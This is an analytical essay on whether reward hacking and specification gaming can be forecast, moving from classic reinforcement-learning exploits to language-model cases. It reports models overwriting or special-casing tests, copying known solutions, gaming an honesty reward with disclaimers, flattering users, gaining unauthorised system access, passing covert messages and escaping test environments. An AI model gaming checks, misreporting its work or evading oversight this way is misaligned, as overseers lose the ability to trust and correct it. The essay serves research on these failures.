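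The evolved table is a less obvious false alarm. The score did not measure appearance, comfort or construction cost, yet people used one of the tables for nearly two decades. Perhaps requiring stability and a flat top is enough to rule out most bad tables, or raising the score may not have made the omitted qualities worse.

In Go, a win leaves nothing more to gain, the rules determine the result of every finished game, and AlphaGo's designers wanted only wins. Krakovna and colleagues use AlphaGo's Move 37, which surprised human experts, as an example of what an optimiser can do when the specification is right.

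The same kind of reward has nevertheless failed in other software. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a reimplementation of AlphaGo that learned to pass forever when passing was allowed. In a 1997 student competition, programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many matches by choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents tried to expand their representation of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed.

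In early StarCraft experiments without the extra reward for damage, the units learned to leave the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's own, fairly competent AI then took over and fought for them. Someone who read only the reward would have made much the same forecast for all these games, because the difference was in the surrounding software.

### Wording and implementation

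In the twelve cases, a forecaster could have predicted the form of five of the six exploits that follow from wording, but only one of the six that follow from implementation. The brick exploit could belong in either group, since the wrong reference point could be considered a programming error. Moving it to the implementation group changes the figures to four of five and two of seven, so the difference remains.

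Anyone can work through the consequences of a written rule, but designers normally don't know about a bug that remains, because they would have fixed it if they did. Lehman and colleagues say that exploits of such bugs surprise researchers almost by definition.

Reading the reward function is rarely enough to predict an exploit. The boat earned points for hitting targets along the course, which OpenAI had assumed would reflect progress in the race. To predict that the boat would circle, someone also had to know that the targets reappeared and that three of them were close together in a lagoon.

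Suppose, using invented figures, that the course has 60 targets and takes 120 seconds to finish, while a loop through the three targets takes 5 seconds. A boat that circles for 120 seconds hits 72 targets, 20 per cent more than it would by finishing. If the loop takes 8 seconds, the boat hits only 45 in that time, and circling beats finishing only if the boat can continue for more than 160 seconds. The real boat scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average, although it kept catching fire and crashing into other boats.

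A similar exploit had already appeared in 1998, when researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the goal. The bicycle, the boat and the StarCraft units could all keep earning reward for the same action because something restored the opportunity each time. A forecaster who had studied the bicycle could have checked, for any later reward, whether the optimiser could undo its own progress and earn reward for it again.

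Dharna and colleagues point out that similar exploits recur under different training methods. In 1994, creatures evolved to be tall and fall over, and later ones trained by reinforcement learning grew very long legs and fell forward to reach a goal. Old cases may therefore help more than the general features do in predicting what form an exploit will take, at least for rewards that resemble earlier ones.

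Fixing the wording of a reward doesn't always remove the exploit. When Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump, he first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some became tall towers. He then scored them by how high the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Creatures now grew a heavy head on a long pole, fell head first, and swung the foot of the pole into the air. Both times, it would have helped to ask how a creature could get the measured block or centre of gravity high up without jumping.

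An implementation flaw can mislead a forecaster about the direction of an exploit as well as its form. The aircraft's braking software scored well if it put little stress on the aircraft, which would normally favor gentle braking. The search found that enormous forces earned a perfect score, because a force too large for the computer to store could be recorded as zero, much as a four-digit counter rolls over from 9,999 to 0. A forecaster who assumed that lower forces would always score better would have predicted the wrong behavior, even if they were right that an exploit existed.

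Q\*bert has two flaws, only one of which was foreseeable. The agent learned to jump off the edge and lure an enemy into following, earning points without losing a life. This bug was already known, so anyone with a list of the game's bugs could have predicted this exploit. Even the game's original developers hadn't known about the other bug, which raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

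The Oracle task in NetHack is the exception among the implementation cases. The agent was supposed to find the Oracle deep in a dungeon, but the program checked only whether the Oracle's symbol appeared next to the player. An agent stayed on the first level, killed and ate a yellow mould, and began to hallucinate. Monsters then changed their appearance at every step until one looked like the Oracle. The agent apparently succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts.

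Hallucination is an ordinary part of NetHack, so an experienced player who knew how the check worked could have described this exploit in advance. That player could still have been wrong about whether training would find it, because earlier methods had not. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers credited the discovery to a better exploration method, which exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game.

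The two kinds of exploit are not always separable. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever. One could attribute this to the reward, which ignored distance, or to the playing area, which had no boundary, and the researchers changed both.

When a forecaster can't spot a flaw by reading the reward, searching for it may work better. The overflow in the aircraft simulator helped inspire methods that use evolution to find bugs in software. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes a similar approach in which an agent looks for exploits in the training environments before training begins. The developers fix what the agent finds but keep checking during training, because the model may discover shortcuts the first search missed.

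## Testing the criteria on the training of language models

Developers train language models mainly on two kinds of proxy, preference scores and automatic checks. The scores come from people who rate or compare answers, or from a reward model that imitates them. The checks include the tests that a program has to pass. Language models are a harder test of the six questions than the boats and toy bricks were, because a language model has already learned a great deal about programming and grading before this training starts, and recent models sometimes reason about who is scoring them.

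The table scores six such proxies on the same questions. Anyone scoring them today already knows the outcomes, so the scores are probably too generous again. The table leaves out heavy-tailed error because judging it would require measured scores.

| Proxy | Exploit | Features visible beforehand | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices between two answers | Longer answers | Open-ended, cue, reachable | Direction |
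| Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Flattery | Open-ended, cue, omitted, reachable | Direction |
| Reward model for a "nerdy" personality | Frequent mentions of goblins | Untested | Existence |
| Reward for honesty | Piles of disclaimers | Open-ended, untested, cue, reachable | Direction |
| Passing tests that the model can read | Program that stores the tests' answers | Cue, omitted, reachable | Form |
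| Passing tests that the model can edit | Disabled check or easier problem | Cue, reachable | Form |

### Longer answers

Developers have known for years that raters and reward models often prefer longer answers. A longer answer is more likely to contain what the rater was looking for, and a hurried rater may mistake length for thoroughness.

A developer can forecast the direction of such a drift by measuring how a trait and the score vary together before training. The method comes from evolutionary biology, where the Price equation relates the change in a trait's average to its covariance with reproductive success. For a language model, it becomes

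change in average trait = Cov(w, z),

where z is the trait, such as an answer's length, and w is the factor by which a training update changes the probability of that answer. Suppose half of a model's answers have 100 words and half have 200. If an update multiplies the probability of each short answer by 0.9 and of each long one by 1.1, the covariance is 5, and the average length rises from 150 words to 155. (The full equation has another term for changes in the trait itself, but an answer's length is fixed.)

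*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this equation on patterns of activity inside a model. The reward depended only on correct answers to school mathematics problems. Over 20 updates, patterns that initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and those that correlated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened by the third to fifth update, although the model's accuracy kept improving. The initial correlation therefore predicted the direction of the change but not how long it would last.

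GRPO compares answers to the same question, so the developer has to do the same to predict whether training will favor longer or shorter answers. Hard questions tend to get long answers and low scores, so length may look like a disadvantage across a whole dataset even if the longer of two answers to any one question usually scores higher.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the problem.

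OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Invented figures show how that can happen. Suppose slightly more flattery lowers the main reward by 1 and raises user feedback by 2. If the main reward has 80 per cent of the weight and user feedback has 20, flattery loses 0.8 and gains 0.4, so training discourages it. Shifting 10 percentage points of weight to user feedback leaves flattery with a net loss of 0.1. A second shift of the same size gives it a net gain of 0.2. Someone who tested either shift alone would have seen no reason to worry, so a forecaster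 has to examine the combined reward.

The shift toward sycophancy was predictable from the use of thumbs-up ratings alone, because users may press thumbs-up whether an answer helps them or just pleases them. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. But none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and OpenAI didn't ask its expert testers to look for it.

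Some testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because a trial with a small number of users had gone well. That trial was a poor safeguard because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal it had just added to the reward.

OpenAI was most wrong about severity. It had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance. The harm also depended on a factor outside the reward, since many more people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A user can rate a reply within seconds but may need months to find out whether the advice was any good.

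### Goblins

In early 2026 several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to Rogero's summary of OpenAI's explanation, the company had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and the reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures than to similar answers that didn't. The trained models picked up the habit, and OpenAI used some of their answers to train new models, which spread it further.

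Reasoning alone would probably not have led anyone from "nerdy" to goblins, since dragons, puns or quotations from *Star Trek* would have seemed at least as likely. Measurement might have worked better. A developer could score a large sample of answers, calculate the covariance between the score and the presence of each word, and look at the words with the highest covariance. Enough of the answers would have to mention goblins for the pattern to be noticeable, just as identifying the reward model that favoured apologies required enough apologies.

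### Automatic tests for code

Passing a set of tests is a sign of a working program only under certain conditions, and each condition suggests what a model might do if it fails:

- The tests cover enough cases. If they don't, the program can store the expected answers.
- The program behaves the same way under test as in normal use. If it can recognise a test, it can treat that input as a special case.
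- The model can't change the tests. If it can, it may overwrite them.
- The model has to work out the solution. If somebody has published one, it can copy that.

All of these have happened. The SimHack experiments included stored answers and overwritten tests. For special cases, Rogero quotes the reasoning of an OpenAI model in training. The tests supplied no input, so the model planned to report success whenever the input was empty. As for copying, the software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at programming tasks, and the reviewer judged that 63 per cent of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution.

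So a forecaster can predict the form of these exploits much better than that of exploits against preference scores. There are only a few conditions, and programmers know them well because people have cheated on tests in the same ways.

How often a model will cheat is a separate question. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, reported in 2025 that models cheated in 80 per cent of attempts at one task, according to Rogero. Adding "please do not cheat" made no difference. Models cheated in 95 per cent of attempts when asked to use only methods that the designer intended, and in 70 per cent when told "please do not reward hack". Every figure is a multiple of 5, so each may come from only about 20 attempts, and if so the differences could be due to chance. In 2026 METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at tasks in an early version of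 MirrorCode, another programming test.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tests that contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass them only by ignoring what it was asked to do. Stronger models generally cheated more, except for Anthropic's.

These figures don't say whether a model that cheats on one task will cheat on another. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted known flaws in 21 text games and gave twelve models access to a simulated file system. In single-player games, a model could read a file containing the solution or exploit a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, it could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. The software recorded each exploit automatically. The table gives the share of runs, each lasting three games, in which a model used the exploit at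 least once:

| Model | Reads solution | Exploits bug | Reads opponent's instructions | Inserts text for opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 8% | 34% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56% | 32% | 26% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 6% |
| Average of all twelve | 13% | 35% | 18% | 4% |

Across the twelve models, the correlation between reading the hidden solution and exploiting a bug is about 0.01. Each model had at most 25 runs for the bugs, so a moderate relationship could exist and not show up by chance. Still, knowing how often a model read hidden solutions would have been almost no help in predicting how often it exploited bugs in these runs.

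Most of the five models tested cheated more when the games were harder, which agrees with what Lyu and colleagues found in training. Roth and colleagues also had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of earlier games. The models often found the hidden answer only after several games, but once they had used it, they nearly always did so again. A single-game test will therefore underestimate how much a model cheats over a long session.

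*Hack-Verifiable Environments* measures the behavior of models that have already been trained, so it does not show how training changes them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* partly addresses this with four games that contain planted loopholes, and reports that models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being instructed to. In both studies, the researchers already knew what form the exploits would take and tested only whether models would use them.

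A forecaster can learn more from the examples a model has already been trained on. In Countdown-Code, the number puzzle in which a model can rewrite the check on its answer, Khalifa and colleagues trained versions of three small models on 2,000 example solutions, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent cheated. During later reinforcement learning, versions trained on more cheating examples generally started cheating sooner, and the 5 per cent version was always the slowest. For one model the share affected only the speed, and all three versions eventually cheated about 80 per cent of the time. For another, the 5 per cent version levelled off at about 19 per cent, while the others reached about 45 to 52 per cent.

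The stronger model that wrote the solutions in their original data sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an honest answer. The researchers kept every solution that passed the check, which is common practice. Anyone could have predicted that cheats would get through, because a filter that uses the proxy can't remove an exploit of that proxy.

### Whether repairs make the next exploit harder to predict

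Developers who find an exploit usually repair the proxy and continue training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and reward hacks and faulty settings were appearing faster than staff could fix or filter them out. In April the company stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and put them back into use only after repairs.

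Most records of reward hacking list only the failures, but Anthropic knows both which environments it flagged and which it didn't. It could therefore check whether any of the six features is more common among the flagged environments, but it hasn't published such a comparison. The labels would be imperfect, because some flagged environments were merely broken, some flawed ones escaped detection, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

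Models can also exploit a reward that was added later. In February, Anthropic undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding more and more disclaimers. The model had also begun to address notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Someone could have predicted the disclaimers by asking what would raise the honesty score and whether it would stop rising. The notes were much harder to predict, because the model learned to write them in other environments that did mention a reviewer, and nobody could have discovered this by studying one reward at a time.

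After a proxy is patched, the direction of the next exploit is often as easy to predict as that of the first, but its form is harder to predict. Rogero describes an example. When agents can't find leaked answers to a test on the web, they look for the test's source code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The Qwen Team, which develops models at Alibaba, blocked certain GitHub actions, and its agents tried other commands. In other cases, agents have looked for copies on other sites. The agents look for the published answer each time, so the direction stays the same, but after each patch the forecaster has to consider more obscure ways of finding it.

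Sampling also becomes less useful. Developers tend to fix the exploit they notice, which is usually the most common one. The next one is then likely to be rarer, so a sample of the same size may easily miss it.

Sometimes the next exploit resembles the last one. For more than two months, OpenAI's models exploited an internal system for managing software, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. After the system crashed in July 2026, OpenAI removed that access and patched the weaknesses. Days later, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system, so a forecast that they would try again would have been right. Soon afterwards, they reached the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which would have been much harder to predict from the earlier message-passing.

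Blocking one exploit doesn't always lead to another, either. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), an agent could usually open something with a key but occasionally needed a hammer. If the model almost never tried the hammer before training, training reduced that small chance by between a quarter and a half. By the same logic, a rare exploit should become rarer if honest work usually succeeds. But if a task can't be solved honestly, blocking one exploit leaves other exploits as the only way to earn reward. Anthropic reports that such tasks and tasks that are easy to cheat on contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

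Repairs can also go beyond patching individual flaws. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) returns to Countdown-Code and adds a learned reward for resembling human demonstrations. Training on the test result alone quickly produced cheating. Training on both rewards produced very little, even though 10 per cent of the demonstrations contained cheating, and the model solved nearly as many puzzles as one trained on the true reward. The method needs demonstrations that mostly show the desired behaviour, and these may not exist for tasks that people can't do. Rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor that looks for cheating can teach the model to conceal its cheating.

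### Models that reason about their grader

All six questions depend on the forecaster being able to list the proxy's weak points. A model that reasons about its grader can search for weak points that nobody listed. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about hidden tests. Developers hide these tests so that models can't tailor programs to them.

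*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is difficult to observe because, if the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developer.

To separate them, the researchers changed models' beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preferences rather than the users'.

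They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. In a separate test, a model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
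|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, but this compares only two versions from one run, and the trend on the coding tests varied from test to test. Training on either set of documents also had the side effect of making the earlier version much more honest, perhaps simply because the documents discussed honesty so much.

The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. This was a course project on one model, and differences in the amount or kind of training could explain the null result. Still, the null result is evidence against assuming that any reinforcement learning will produce reward-seeking.

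Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The toy model in *Physics of RL* had already given a similar result.

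A simplified calculation shows why variety in training environments matters. Suppose each rewarded use of a strategy multiplies its odds by 1.1, and training lasts 100 steps. With ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them is rewarded 10 times, while a strategy that works everywhere is rewarded 100 times. The general strategy's odds therefore grow by a factor of 1.1⁹⁰, or about 5,300, relative to the trick's. With two environments, the factor is only 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. A general strategy that starts out 1,000 times rarer than the trick would therefore overtake it with ten environments but not with two.

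But doing the task honestly is also a general strategy. If honest work earns reward in 90 per cent of environments and reward-seeking earns it in all of them, reward-seeking gains a factor of only 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, over honest work in 100 steps, but about 14,000 in 1,000 steps. A forecaster therefore needs to know what share of the environments reward something other than honest work and how long training will last. Anthropic's figure of more than 10 per cent suggests that the share can be substantial, although it includes environments with other faults.

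Reward-seeking weakens some forecasts based on a proxy's structure more than others. An ordinary optimiser finds exploits by chance, so a flaw can stay unused for a long time because no route leads to it. A model that looks for flaws will use many that random search would miss. If such a model can reach a flaw that would increase its reward, one can forecast more confidently that exploitation will occur. The form of the exploitation becomes harder to forecast, because the model may find more flaws than the forecaster does.

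The form also depends on what the model believes about the grader, and that belief may be wrong. OpenAI describes how a model can correctly recognise that it is in an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, when the intended behaviour is to refuse dangerous ones. This would have been easy to predict from the model's belief, but studying the grader wouldn't have revealed it. In their experiment, Højmark and colleagues chose the model's belief, and the behaviour followed. Asking a model what it thinks its grader will accept, as Beigi and colleagues did, could therefore recover some of the missing information if the model answers truthfully.

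Motives other than reward-seeking could lead to the same behaviour during training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that do well in training, and not an especially likely one. Two models with different motives of this kind might exploit the same proxy in the same way but behave differently once nobody is scoring them.

How severe the harm will be may be the hardest part to forecast, because the harm can occur outside the environments where the model learned to exploit the proxy. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked simulated outside systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward. The company's public models did nothing as bad in the same simulations. Someone who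 examined the 80 environments could have predicted that the model would cheat in them, but could hardly have predicted that it would attack third parties.

Checks on the finished model can also miss such problems. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In a later assessment, Anthropic said its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

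### Forecasts made in advance

Few people have published forecasts about particular proxies and then checked them, but some broader statements are old enough to check against later results. In 2022, Gao and colleagues warned about deliberate manipulation. The same year, as vigji notes, the researcher Ajeya Cotra described how training might produce models that pursue reward instead of the intended task.

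| Forecast | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models may manipulate a proxy deliberately (Gao and colleagues) | 2022 | Existence right, but no date or form |
| Training may produce models that care about reward (Cotra) | 2022 | Partly supported by the o3 tests |
| The GPT-4o update will be fairly subtle (OpenAI) | 2025 | Severity wrong |
| Which of two known exploits will emerge first, and when (Lyu and colleagues) | 2026 | Order and onset right in six runs |
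| Reward-seeking will increase in future models (Højmark and colleagues) | 2026 | Undecided |

The two forecasts from 2022 were far-sighted, but they would have been hard to prove wrong because they were only about what might happen. The o3 tests only partly support Cotra's forecast. They show that the model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader wants, but they do not show whether it cares about reward for its own sake. Lyu and colleagues made a precise and correct forecast, but they had themselves taught the model the exploits.

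Højmark and colleagues base their forecast on developers' increasing use of reinforcement learning and models' growing ability to recognise their situation. METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested on the same system can't confirm the forecast, because it was published a month before the forecast. A fair test would apply the same method to later models and compare those trained with more reinforcement learning to those trained with less. Developers would also have to report the models in which reward-seeking didn't increase.
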